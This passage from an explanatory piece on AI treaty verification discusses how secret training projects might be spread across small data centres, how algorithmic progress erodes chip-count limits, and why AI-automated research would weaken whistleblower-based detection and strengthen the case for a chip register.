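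Developers are also getting better at training one model across several distant sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may therefore have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Six sites with about 5,000 chips each could match the project in the illustration, and each would use around 7 MW, below the level at which the satellite software worked. But more sites would mean more staff and equipment to hide, and the heavy traffic between them might attract attention.

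The two sides are partly answering different questions. After about four years of such halvings, a project with 1.5% of the world's chips could train a model that would take all of the world's chips to train today. It might still be far behind the declared projects, which would have improved as well. That is reassuring if governments mainly fear that a rival will take the lead, but much less so if they fear a particular ability, such as designing a biological weapon, which is dangerous whether or not someone else has a better model.

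The AI Futures Project proposes to slow the discovery of new methods while allowing the number of declared chips to grow. It reasons that ideas spread to secret projects but chips do not. Tom Davidson, mentioned in *Additional research for Plan A*, objects that this would build up a large stock of computing power that governments could quickly turn to dangerous uses if the agreement broke down.

Using AI to do AI research could matter even more than the falling number of chips. A secret project now needs both chips and experts, and the experts may talk. Scher expects AI systems to do much, perhaps all, of this research by the time any treaty takes effect. A project that once needed 5,000 people might then need 50, and whistleblowers and interviews, which Scher ranks among the most useful methods, would be far less likely to expose it. Inspectors would have to rely more on the chip register,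 so governments have a reason to start one while a secret project still needs many people to keep quiet.
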